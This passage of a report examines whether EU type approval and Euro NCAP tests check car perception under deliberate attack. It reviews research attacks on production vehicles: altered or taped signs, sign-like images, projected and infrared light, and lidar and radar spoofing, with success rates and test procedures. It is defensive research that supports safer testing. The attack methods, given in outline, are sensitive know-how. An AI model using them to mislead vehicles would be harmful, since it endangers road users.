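# Do vehicle approval and consumer safety tests check perception under deliberate attack?

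## Perception attacks and the ways cars are tested

Engineers use "perception" to mean the sensors and software that a car uses to detect and classify road users, signs, markings and obstacles. The sensors are cameras, radar and, on some cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Emergency braking and speed-limit displays in human-driven cars depend on perception, and driverless taxis rely entirely on it to see. A perception attack deliberately changes what these sensors receive, for example with an altered sign or a false laser return, to make the car misread the scene.

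In much of the world, laboratories that answer to a government authority examine a new car model before it can be sold, and consumer organisations buy cars, drive them at dummies and publish ratings. These tests developed in response to accidents, which differ from attacks because an attacker deliberately looks for the conditions in which the car performs worst.

### From sensor to brakes

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a computer security review by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes automated driving as a chain of three stages. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions and labels. Planning works out where the car is, predicts where the objects will go and picks a path and a speed. Control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so if perception labels a stop sign as something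 else, planning picks a speed without taking the stop sign into account.

The sensors make different kinds of errors. A camera produces a flat image, and a neural network draws a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and can read signs and the colour of traffic lights, but they work poorly in the dark. Lidar sends out infrared pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. It measures distance precisely but can't read lettering. Radar transmits radio chirps and compares each with its echo to measure both distance and speed. It works in fog and rain but captures only a coarse outline of objects.

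Many automated cars therefore combine data from several sensors, which is called fusion. In early fusion, the software merges the raw data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor produces its own detections, and the software then compares them. For example, it may project the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and accept the two detections as one object if the boxes overlap by more than a set threshold. Fusion helps when one sensor fails, but it also gives an attacker a new target, the rule for deciding which sensor to trust.

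### Interfering from outside

An outsider can disturb this chain without access to the car's computers. In 41 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the attacker manipulates what reaches the sensor.

The simplest way to attack perception is to change the scene with stickers, paint or odd objects. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a study led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) cite graffiti that made a sign classifier mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Attackers usually design such marks by running a classifier, measuring how its output responds to small changes in the image, and adjusting the pattern until the label changes. A printed pattern may not keep working as the car approaches, because the camera's view of it changes. Attackers partly overcome this by optimising the pattern over many simulated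 distances and angles at once. Lane markings can be altered in the same way, and three-dimensional objects such as foil-wrapped boards or unusual roof cargo can mislead lidar and radar as well.

A projector can put a deceptive image on a road, a wall or another vehicle and then remove it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe one version in *SoK*, a separate review of 121 papers, in which the attacker switches the projection on and off in short bursts to evade anomaly-detection software. An attacker can also aim light directly at the camera. Strong light and lasers distort the image. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) points out that infrared is particularly attractive to attackers because a camera can register a pattern that people standing beside it cannot see.

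Lidar and radar both detect objects from returning signals, which an attacker can fake. An attacker can fool lidar by firing laser pulses that match the victim's wavelength, pulse width and timing closely enough to pass for reflections. The false points can form a ghost vehicle or mask a real one. Newer lidars make this harder with timing checks and coded pulses. An attacker can fool radar by transmitting an imitation of its chirp to create a phantom object, or by sending a strong signal that overwhelms the receiver and hides a real object.

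A wrong detection does not necessarily cause a wrong manoeuvre, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An attacker who wants a car to brake hard could try to make a ghost car appear right in front of it, but placing false points closer than about five metres remains difficult against modern lidars and good detection software. The better approach, in their analysis, is a ghost at medium range that moves and persists over many frames. The tracking software then treats it as a vehicle, the prediction software extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes. Even this works only if the fusion rule lets the lidar outweigh a camera that shows an empty road. Similarly, a doctored sign may have no effect on a car that also uses a map.

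Fooling a classifier on a laboratory computer therefore proves little about a car, and most of the literature has gone little further. Khan and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed used recorded data or simulation, and only some tested attacks physically. Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade attacks on a four-step scale, from a flaw in a type of algorithm that cars also use to a reported vulnerability in a car on the road. Of the five attacks on already trained models in their 2024 selection, four were at the second step, where the flaw is shown on a driving task but not in a vehicle.

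Attacks also differ in what they require of the attacker. Security specialists describe this in a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want to hide a real object or make the car detect one that isn't there. A "white-box" attacker has the full design of the car's software, while a "black-box" attacker can only watch how the car behaves. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while the lidar and radar work mostly assumed inside knowledge. Stickers, though crude, are therefore a more plausible threat from a stranger at the roadside than attacks on lidar or radar.

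### Natural and adversarial robustness

A perception system has natural robustness if it perceives correctly despite rain, glare, dirt, clutter or unusual objects that nobody put there to deceive it, and adversarial robustness if it does so despite inputs that someone chose to cause an error.

Reflective clothing can cause a natural failure, since it is not designed to defeat a camera. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, a team including Watson Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show body movement, and the team lit the crossing at three levels. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit the mannequin when it wore the strips, according to CarSifu's *Car safety tech has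 ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests* (2025). The institute's president, David Harkey, called it "untenable" that clothes people wear for safety may hide them from the car, in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

The graffiti on the stop sign is the adversarial counterpart, since somebody worked out which marks would make a classifier fail. Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore distinguish benign accuracy, measured with no attacker present, from adversarial accuracy, measured while someone is trying to lower it. High benign accuracy does not guarantee high adversarial accuracy, because a classifier may get nearly every ordinary sign right, in every kind of weather, and still fail on the single pattern that an attacker has computed for it.

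Tests of natural robustness give some protection against deliberate attacks, because an attack can exploit a weakness that also occurs naturally. Someone who dressed a dummy in reflective strips and stood it in a dark lane to cause a crash would be exploiting the same weakness that IIHS found, and a carmaker that had fixed the weakness would also have stopped that attack. How much protection the tests give is a matter of luck, because nobody chose the test conditions with an attacker in mind.

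There is still a fair argument for putting natural failures first, because they have a record of casualties. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, is examining nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in which Tesla's driving software failed to detect in time that conditions such as glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that real-world failures of vision systems are generally treated as benign incidents, and that many AI engineers regard adversarial inputs as more of a performance problem than a security one.

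### Two senses of "adversarial testing"

The phrase "adversarial testing" can mislead readers of test documents. In the literature on scenario-based testing, where testers run a driving function through defined traffic situations and vary the speeds and positions, it usually means that other road users behave aggressively.

*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a second vehicle learns by trial and error to obstruct the car under test. A parameter α, ranging from 0 to π/2, sets how hostile the second vehicle is. Its reward for obstructing the other car is weighted by sin α and its reward for making efficient progress of its own by cos α, so only progress is rewarded at 0 and only obstruction at π/2. The second vehicle can slow down, cruise or speed up, but it cannot falsify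 what the other car senses, so the simulation tests that car's decisions.

Even in this sense, "adversarial" is loosely defined. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that the field has no agreed definition of how aggressive a test is. They also prove that when testers know nothing about a system's internals, methods that sample the same situations differently are equally efficient on average, so testing the dangerous cases first brings no general advantage.

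A car could come through a thousand reckless cut-ins of this kind and still misread a sign with four stickers on it.

### Who does the testing

Countries that apply United Nations and European Union vehicle rules use type approval, in which a national approval authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the requirements. A technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, usually does the hands-on work. The EU's framework regulation contains few technical requirements and refers to Commission acts or UN regulations for the rest. The UN regulations cover subjects including emergency braking and, in Regulation 155, cybersecurity.

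Older regulations typically prescribe a test under a few conditions and set a pass mark for those conditions alone. Newer ones, especially for automated driving, state what the vehicle must achieve across a range of conditions and leave the choice of test cases open. In principle, this gives testers more room to include difficult cases, but whether anyone uses it to test deliberate attacks is a separate question. Authorities can also retest production cars after sale, a practice called market surveillance.

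In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model beforehand. Tesla had already certified its Cybercab, which lacks a conventional steering wheel and brake pedal, when the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into the process and data behind the certification on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered commercial service (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

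Consumer test programmes are separate from legal approval. Euro NCAP, the best known in Europe, obtains cars already on the market, compares them under standard procedures and publishes the ratings. It cannot ban a car from the road, but a poor rating can embarrass the maker. Its testers use driving robots, satellite positioning accurate to about a centimetre, and standard dummies of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on low platforms that a vehicle can run over without harm. Because Euro NCAP announces its procedures in advance, manufacturers can design for them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a maker could tune a system to react to the standard targets but not to pedestrians in different clothes. The reflective-strip result shows the kind of failure this would cause, but it is not evidence that Honda or Mazda tuned their systems this way.

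### Grades of evidence

Suppose a manufacturer states that its sign recognition withstands stickers. The statement may rest on four quite different kinds of support.

The weakest evidence is a claim in a dossier, the file that a manufacturer submits to a tester or an authority. The claim may be true and backed by months of good engineering, but only the manufacturer, which wants the approval, vouches for it. An audit provides stronger evidence because the assessor reads the file, questions the engineers and checks whether the risk analysis and test records support the claim, though possibly without seeing the car drive past a sign altered with stickers. In a witnessed test, the assessor watches the car drive past the sign while the manufacturer's staff set up and run the trial. This shows whether the car coped on the day, but the manufacturer may have chosen the sticker. The manufacturer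 loses control over what the car will meet only when assessors run the test themselves, under conditions they choose.

The grade shows who stands behind a result but not how much the testing covered. An assessor who tries one sign in good daylight may learn less than a candid dossier on five hundred signs would reveal. Approval files are mostly confidential, so the manufacturer, or even the technical service, may have tried an attack even if the public procedure never mentions one.

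### Four questions for any test

Four questions bring out how much a given test can reveal about perception attacks.

1. Does the procedure define an attacker? A threat model can be a single line ("a person with a printer and no knowledge of the software"), but without one a tester has no basis for choosing one sticker over another.
2. Does it present manipulated input? The car must meet a sign, image, light or signal that someone has altered in order to deceive it. Rain does not count, and neither does a rude driver in the next lane.
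3. Who runs the test? The answer may be the manufacturer, the manufacturer under an assessor's eye, or the assessor alone. If the assessor has only read documents, nobody independent has run a test at all.
4. What counts as a pass? It might be a correct reading of the sign, a collision avoided, a warning to the driver in good time, or an assessor's satisfaction with the paperwork.

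## Attacks by researchers on production cars

Several research groups have run tests that answer those four questions, using cars that anyone could buy or rent. They put an altered sign or marking in front of the car, drove it themselves and set a rule for what counted as a successful attack. Their results indicate what an official test could find if it included an attacker.

### Stickers and tape, 2019 and 2020

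Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three ways of interfering with a Tesla Model S. Stickers on the road made Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, misjudge the lane and steer into the oncoming one. A doctored image on a television in front of the windscreen switched on the wipers. The team also broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, an ordinary hack that does not involve perception. The security-news site Cyware identifies the car as a Model S 75 with version 2.5 of Tesla's hardware. Keen's announcement does not give the number of trials or the success rate.

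It is unclear how well the stickers would work in traffic. A few months later, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that Keen had not yet demonstrated its fake lane in real driving conditions. Keen also knew more about the car than a stranger would. The abstract of its paper, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, mentions root privilege, meaning full administrative control of the Autopilot computer.

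Tesla replied that the stickers were not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. This argument depends on a driver who is watching the road, so it does not apply to driverless taxis. In its published reply, Tesla mentioned security updates against the gamepad takeover but no change to lane recognition. The report did not qualify for Tesla's bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who find flaws, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*.

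Morgulis and colleagues at the car-electronics supplier Harman attacked the sign recognition of an unnamed production car without access to its software. They generated about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, tested them on their own classifier, kept about 100 and printed a hand-picked selection of those. They then drove the car past the printed signs for several laps of a test track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h and in changing light.

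About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these worked on almost every lap. Some made it report the wrong speed limit. Others froze the sign-recognition system for about a minute, which the team had not expected but counted as a success. The team had initially expected fewer than 5% of the signs to carry over to the car. The 40% applies only to signs that had survived heavy selection, but a real attacker could make the same selection, so it is a fair measure of what a patient attacker might achieve.

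A much simpler alteration worked on older Teslas. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. A piece of tape on the "3" of a 35 mph sign made the camera read 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate toward that speed, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*.

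McAfee informed Tesla in September 2019 and Mobileye in October, and neither announced a plan to fix the 2016 cars. Mobileye said that more recent versions of its camera handled such signs. It also argued, TechSpot reports, that a human could have misread the sign. The researchers failed to reproduce the attack on newer versions of the Model S and Model X, according to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*. Tesla had by then switched to its own cameras.

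### Hidden signs on a car park roof

Also in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues published *Phantom of the ADAS*, on "split-second phantom attacks" against advanced driver-assistance systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) groups that work with attacks on the camera itself. Wang, Xie and colleagues studied sign-recognition software instead, asking whether attacks that work on researchers' models also work on production cars. They presented their results at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2025.

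The study assumes a black-box attacker, who designs a pattern to deceive a freely available recognition model (a surrogate) and hopes that it will also deceive the car, an effect known as transfer. Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks with the best evidence of transfer in the physical world. All three are hiding attacks, in which stickers on a genuine sign make the software miss it.

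The team rebuilt the attacks because the original code was not public. On the research models used in the original papers, one rebuilt attack did better than the published version, and the other two came within three percentage points of their published results. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

The team borrowed or rented four cars. To protect the manufacturers, it lists five models without revealing which four it tested: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of the four cars recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates, that gives 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, driving towards the sign at 5 mph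 from about 50 metres away.

The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The stickers hid the sign in 2 of the 30 combinations, or 6.7%, whereas the transfer rates reported in the original papers averaged 51.6%. Both successful combinations involved a stop sign and the same car, and worked on all three runs.

The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. The one with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had shown it working on a commercial vehicle.

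### Why many attacks fail on real cars

Part of the explanation may be that some cars store a sign once they have detected it. Wang and colleagues parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Their software had stored the sign with its position and deleted the entry only after the car had driven past.

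This makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose the software has n chances to register a sign as the car approaches, and the attack works on each with probability p, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work every time, which happens with probability pⁿ. Making a false sign appear requires it to work at least once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one half and n is five, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%.

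Most earlier papers averaged the success rate over all video frames or distances, which conceals this difference. Wang and colleagues devised a stricter measure that takes the stored sign into account, and applied it to the same three attacks on research models. The average transfer rate for hiding fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. Even for a white-box attacker, two of the three attacks scored below 7%.

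But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks the team tried on it, and the car that missed the stop signs did store them. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor. They can rule out map data as an explanation, since no map shows a temporary sign on a car park roof. The car without memory may have resisted the attacks because its software differs too much from the surrogates, but nobody outside the manufacturer can check.

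The experiment may also make the cars look more resistant to attack than they are. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row on one occasion in eight, so some attacks that never succeeded in the test could have a moderate success rate. The low speed of 5 mph probably helped the cars too, because it gave the software unusually long to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

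Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts all of the five brands' sales, as though every model from a brand used the same system.

### False signs

If the analysis of memory is right, false signs should transfer to production cars much better than hidden ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this prediction in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used a text-to-image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that recognition software classifies as a traffic sign. They designed the pictures on research models and then tested them on two production cars from unnamed leading brands.

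The researchers drove each car past the picture ten times in every arrangement, on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. After each pass, they moved the car away and checked that it had cleared its stored signs. An observer in the back seat watched the displays. In 97% of passes, the car showed a nonexistent 5 km/h speed limit or "children crossing" warning.

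Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both this study and the rooftop tests, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. The studies also used different cars and attacks, so memory is not the only possible reason for the gap between 6.7% and 97%.

Mobileye had objected that a person might also misread the taped sign. Ma and colleagues addressed this objection for their own pictures by showing images to 121 people and asking whether each contained a real sign. For the researchers' pictures, 21% said yes, against 90% for genuine signs, so most people would not make the car's mistake. However, only 41% of the participants thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, which made them less inconspicuous than the researchers had hoped.

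A wrong number on the dashboard does modest harm if the driver ignores it. The road trials did not establish whether either car would have braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator with a false stop sign, and the simulated car stopped in all ten trials. The McAfee result is stronger evidence that an attack can change how a car drives, because the production car began to speed up.

| Experiment | Vehicle | Attack and trials | Result | Manufacturer |
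|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Tesla Model S, 2018 software | Road stickers; no trial count | Car steered into the oncoming lane | Called it no real-world concern |
| Morgulis and colleagues | One unnamed car | Altered speed signs; several laps at 30–70 km/h | About 40% of preselected signs worked | Unnamed |
| McAfee | Tesla Model S and X, 2016 | Tape on a 35 mph sign | Camera read 85 mph | No plan to change existing cars |
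| Wang and colleagues | Four unnamed cars, 2023–24 | Stickers to hide signs; three runs per combination at 5 mph | 2 of 30 combinations worked | Informed; anonymous by agreement |
| Ma and colleagues | Two unnamed cars | Pictures that imitate signs; ten passes per arrangement | 97% of passes worked | Anonymous because of disclosure |

### Lidar at driving speed

None of these experiments involved lidar, which most automated taxis carry. Researchers had mainly attacked lidar in laboratories and car parks. In the earlier work surveyed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), no target moved faster than 5 km/h and no attacker stood more than 15 metres away. Aiming is the main obstacle at longer range, because at 100 metres a slight distortion in the optics or a delay in the motor can make the laser miss by several metres.

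Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that automatically finds and tracks the lidar on an approaching vehicle. They used it on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. An attack meant to make objects disappear succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away. The paper gives 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, so a car that detected the object only then would have no margin.

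Some newer lidars use coded pulses, known as pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced the feature to stop lidars from disturbing one another, but it also blocked earlier attacks. The team developed a second attack against it, which removed over 96% of the measured points within the targeted area on all three commercial lidars they tested. A more elaborate code would be harder to defeat, but it would need more laser pulses, and the extra power could endanger people's eyes.

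The sensors were commercial products, but to see whether the attack could cause a crash, Sato and colleagues used a PIXKIT, a development vehicle, running the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. According to their project website, they ran this removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, to avoid damaging the facilities. The vehicle failed to detect a mock car ahead and drove into it.

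The team showed the loss of lidar data at 60 km/h and the collision at 5 km/h, but never both together. A taxi that also uses cameras, radar and other lidars might still have stopped. The attack is also designed for a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and to defeat fingerprinting the attacker must know something about how the sensor scans. These results are good evidence that parts carmakers buy have a weakness, but much weaker evidence that any particular car on the road is vulnerable.

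### What a tester should take from the failures

A carmaker could fairly cite the rooftop tests to counter alarming claims from laboratories. New attacks are still published with results only for research models. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, for example, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a changing near-infrared display to disrupt sign classification. They report high success rates in physical trials on two signs and 12 models, at distances of up to 20 metres.

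The effect on a production car depends partly on details that manufacturers do not publish. Wang and colleagues point out that when an attack makes a car read one sign as another, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If the car keeps its first reading and makes it from more than 20 metres away, an attack that works only at closer range may come too late. If the car stores the latest reading instead, an attack that works only in the last few metres is enough to change it.

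*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey by Gupta and Passerone, proposes common datasets, measures and test protocols for the robustness of vision systems. These would make attacks easier to compare, but they would not by themselves show what a car does with a detection, which was the source of error in the laboratory figures.

For safety, the worst result a tester can find matters more than the average over all attempts. The average here was low, but the car that missed the stop sign failed on six runs out of six in the two successful combinations. An attacker can try several published methods and keep the one that works, as the Harman team did with its 1,500 signs.

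The rooftop result also covers only hiding attacks. A tester who put stickers on stop signs would probably find most cars robust, but might find the same cars vulnerable when shown false signs. A test would have to include both kinds of attack to cover attacks on sign recognition.

Such a test need not take long once the attack patterns exist. Wang and colleagues tested 14 signs, with three runs each, in a little over two hours per car, and spent most of that time driving back to the start and changing the signs. For precise success rates, the team estimates that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change too much for a fair comparison. Testing in an indoor hall would keep the light constant, but it is uncertain how well artificial light would stand in for sunlight.

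### Malicious use

All these cases are demonstrations by researchers, most of whom took care to keep other road users away. They show that some attacks are possible, but not how often anyone tries one. Tesla said in its 2019 reply to Keen that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report. That statement is seven years old, covers one manufacturer and one set of techniques, and comes from a company with an interest in the answer.

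Even an honest manufacturer might not notice an attack. Unlike tape on a sign, a projected image or a laser beam leaves nothing for an investigator to find, and the car's records may show only that it misread the scene. Fernández Llorca and colleagues observed that investigators generally treat failures of vision systems as benign. They could therefore easily classify an attack as an accidental failure, so a shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

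Few people are likely to attempt such attacks at present, however, because someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down. That requires no knowledge of neural networks and also works on human drivers. Perception attacks are more attractive to someone who wants to affect only automated cars, or who wants the interference to disappear afterwards.

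## Speed-limit signs: EU approval and Euro NCAP's road drive

Several attacks on production cars have targeted speed-limit sign recognition, including McAfee's strip of tape and the pictures that made a dashboard show a false 5 km/h limit. A technical service checks this function before a model goes on sale in the EU, and Euro NCAP checks it again for its ratings.

### Intelligent speed assistance

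Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is the EU's legal term for a system that works out the current speed limit, displays it, and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the speed down. ISA has been mandatory on new vehicles sold in the EU since July 2024, as Awan notes in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the tests.

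Manufacturers may use a camera, a digital map or both. The version that holds the speed down works mainly by cutting engine power. Cars and vans may also brake, but at no more than 3 m/s², well short of an emergency stop, and the driver can override it with the accelerator. These limits restrict the harm a false sign could do through ISA alone.

An annex to the regulation lists the speed-limit signs that each member state uses and the limit that each type of vehicle should display for them. Explicit signs show a number, while implicit signs, such as those at the start of a motorway or the edge of a town, set a limit without one. In Bulgaria, for example, a passenger car should display 140 km/h after a motorway sign and 50 km/h after a town sign.

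### Three signs chosen by the assessor

For the main sign test, the technical service sets up at least three different explicit signs on a track or a public road. The car's map must not contain them, and on a public road they must differ from the signs normally there. A driver then passes each sign in the middle of the lane, going faster than the limit it shows. The car passes the test if it displays the correct limit within two seconds of passing the sign, or within ten metres at speeds below 20 km/h. The test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs, such as those at roadworks.

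A similar test covers at least three implicit signs. For the rest of the catalogue, the manufacturer uses documents to show compliance. A laboratory procedure can replace the driving if it has been shown to be equivalent and the manufacturer and the technical service agree to it.

This test has much of what an attack test would need. The assessor chooses the input, puts it in an unexpected place, and makes the car work without its map. With some tape, a technical service could repeat McAfee's experiment the same day. But the rules require signs of standard design in standard positions, not even partly covered and with no significant damage, of which the regulation gives vandalism as an example. The car must also have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow. Testers can depart from the prescribed light and weather only if the manufacturer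 wants this and the technical service agrees.

The sign conditions are somewhat open to interpretation. Damage matters only if it "materially affects" the sign's visual properties, and a few small stickers might not. An infrared pattern projected onto an intact sign neither damages nor physically covers it. Read literally, the regulation therefore still requires the car to display the right number, but it contains no test that would show whether the car does.

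### The approval drive

The technical service also assesses the car on a 400 km drive on public roads, which it may end after 300 km if the score has settled. The score, called the true positive distance, is the distance over which the car had the correct limit, divided by the total distance:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

A car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance overall, and for at least 80% on each of urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar roads. It can therefore have the wrong limit for 40 km of a 400 km drive and still be approved. The manufacturer, the technical service and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand, and must not choose one so extreme that it would decide the result. The technical service may also accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the test.

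The technical service leaves out stretches of road where signs are partly hidden, twisted, missing or ambiguous, unless the manufacturer asks to include them. The manufacturer can also request credit where the car handled such a sign correctly, so a sign that could confuse the car can raise its score but not lower it.

There is a separate exception for false signs. When the car reacts to a stationary sign that does not apply to it, the technical service may omit the error if the sign looked very realistic. This is reasonable, because a convincing replica might fool a driver too. The pictures that Ma and colleagues designed would probably not qualify, because most people could tell them from real signs. If one stood on the route, a car that reacted to it would probably lose marks.

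### Manipulated signs in the recitals

In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the regulation, the European Commission lists "vandalised" and "manipulated" signs among the things that may give ISA ambiguous information. It responds that the driver always remains responsible and that ISA is a "best-effort" aid. It also wanted the tests to demand no more than an average human driver's ability to interpret speed limits.

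This policy is defensible for a display that a driver can ignore or switch off. But a test could include some attacks without requiring more of a car than of a human driver. Most people can see that a piece of street art is not a speed limit, so a car that can't is worse at this than the average driver.

The regulation has one safeguard against tampering. The manufacturer must outline to the technical service, in confidence, how it protects the ISA system against simple unauthorised modification, unless there is another way to check that the system works. This rule covers changes to the car's equipment, such as an owner disabling the warning, but not changes at the roadside.

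The manufacturer must also identify challenging situations in the member states, analyse them and document how the car meets the requirements. The technical service then judges whether the manufacturer has taken reasonable steps. A manufacturer could include altered signs in this analysis, but the regulation does not require it.

### Euro NCAP's 2,000 km

Until recently, Euro NCAP checked speed-limit displays on a 60-mile drive and a test track, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that from 2026 it would verify the displays' accuracy during road tests, which it described as a first. In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, welcomed the change, saying that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) depends entirely on reliable maps and camera recognition.

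Euro NCAP's current procedure is version 1.2 of its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (July 2026). A test laboratory drives the car along a route Euro NCAP has chosen, so the manufacturer has less influence than in the approval drive.

| | EU approval drive | Euro NCAP drive |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 400 km, or over 300 km if the score has settled | At least 2,000 km |
| Countries | No minimum beyond one | Three to five, each with at least 20% of the distance |
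| Darkness | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Road types | At least 25% each of urban, non-urban and motorway | In each country, 5–10% urban, 20–30% interurban and at least 60% highway |
| Correct limit by distance | At least 90%, and 80% on each road type | More than 80% |
| Correct limit by event | Not scored | Scored separately |
| Damaged or covered signs | Left out | No stated exception |

The distance-based measure is again the share of the total distance over which the car displays the correct limit. It earns two points if it exceeds 80%. The event-based measure, also worth two points, is the share of events that the car identifies correctly. An event occurs when the limit changes, when the display changes, or when the car correctly ignores the first instance of a sign that applies only to snow or to other vehicles. A change of limit counts as correctly identified if the display changes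 within two seconds before or after it. At 20 km/h or less, a display change within ten metres also counts. The protocol prints the 80% threshold as "> 80 -10%", which probably means 80% with an allowance of ten percentage points.

Counting events makes errors on short stretches much more visible than measuring by distance. If a car has the right limit for 50 km of motorway and the wrong one in three villages, the villages barely affect its score by distance. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, used both measures on three cars in 2026. The worst, an MG ZS, had the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, just enough to meet the EU threshold, but at only 74.3% of the events. The best, a BMW i5, scored 98.39% by distance and 90.3% by events, as Autocar reports.

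The event measure is also relevant to attacks because it counts any change in the display as an event. A car that reacts to a false sign therefore records an error, even if it corrects itself 100 metres later. The same error would barely affect the distance measure.

### Limits that the manufacturer tests

Four of the 12 points for speed-limit information are for accuracy on the road drive. Three more are for "advanced" limits, which include conditional limits (those that apply only in rain or at certain times, for example), implicit limits and dynamic limits on electronic signs. The manufacturer supplies a dossier for these limits and must show that the car provides this information during at least 80% of typical driving in ten named countries and in at least half of the countries that Euro NCAP covers.

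The evidence comes from the manufacturer's own road drives of about 400 km. Where these are impractical or insufficient, the manufacturer may use track data or tests that run the car's hardware in a simulated environment. The laboratory's drive also passes many such signs, and they all count towards the distance measure, but the event measure includes only the kinds of limit that the manufacturer claims its car can handle.

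Euro NCAP awards up to eight further points for speed control, twice as many as for reading the signs accurately. The full eight go to adaptive cruise control that takes its set speed from the displayed limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. When the limit rises, the car must speed up if traffic allows. This can help drivers keep to the limit, but it also lets a misread sign change the car's speed directly, as McAfee demonstrated with a Tesla. According to Awan, Thatcham Research warns that implausible limits can cause harsh braking or acceleration when they feed into cruise control.

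### One altered sign in 2,000 km

A car that displays the wrong limit for 399 km of a 2,000 km drive still has a distance score of just over 80% and earns both points. If someone altered a sign governing 2 km of the route and the car misread it, the score would fall by 2/2,000, or 0.1 percentage point. On the 400 km approval drive, misreading the same sign would lower the score by 0.5 percentage points, if the technical service counted the sign at all.

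The event measure changes little here. If the drive contained 500 events, one misread sign would lower the score by 0.2 percentage points, or perhaps twice that if the return to the correct limit also counted as an error. At a threshold of 80%, the car could get 99 events wrong and still earn the points. In the score, misreading an altered sign would look the same as missing one hidden behind a lorry.

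In practice, the route is unlikely to contain an altered sign that an attacker has designed with care. The distance score is a weighted average:

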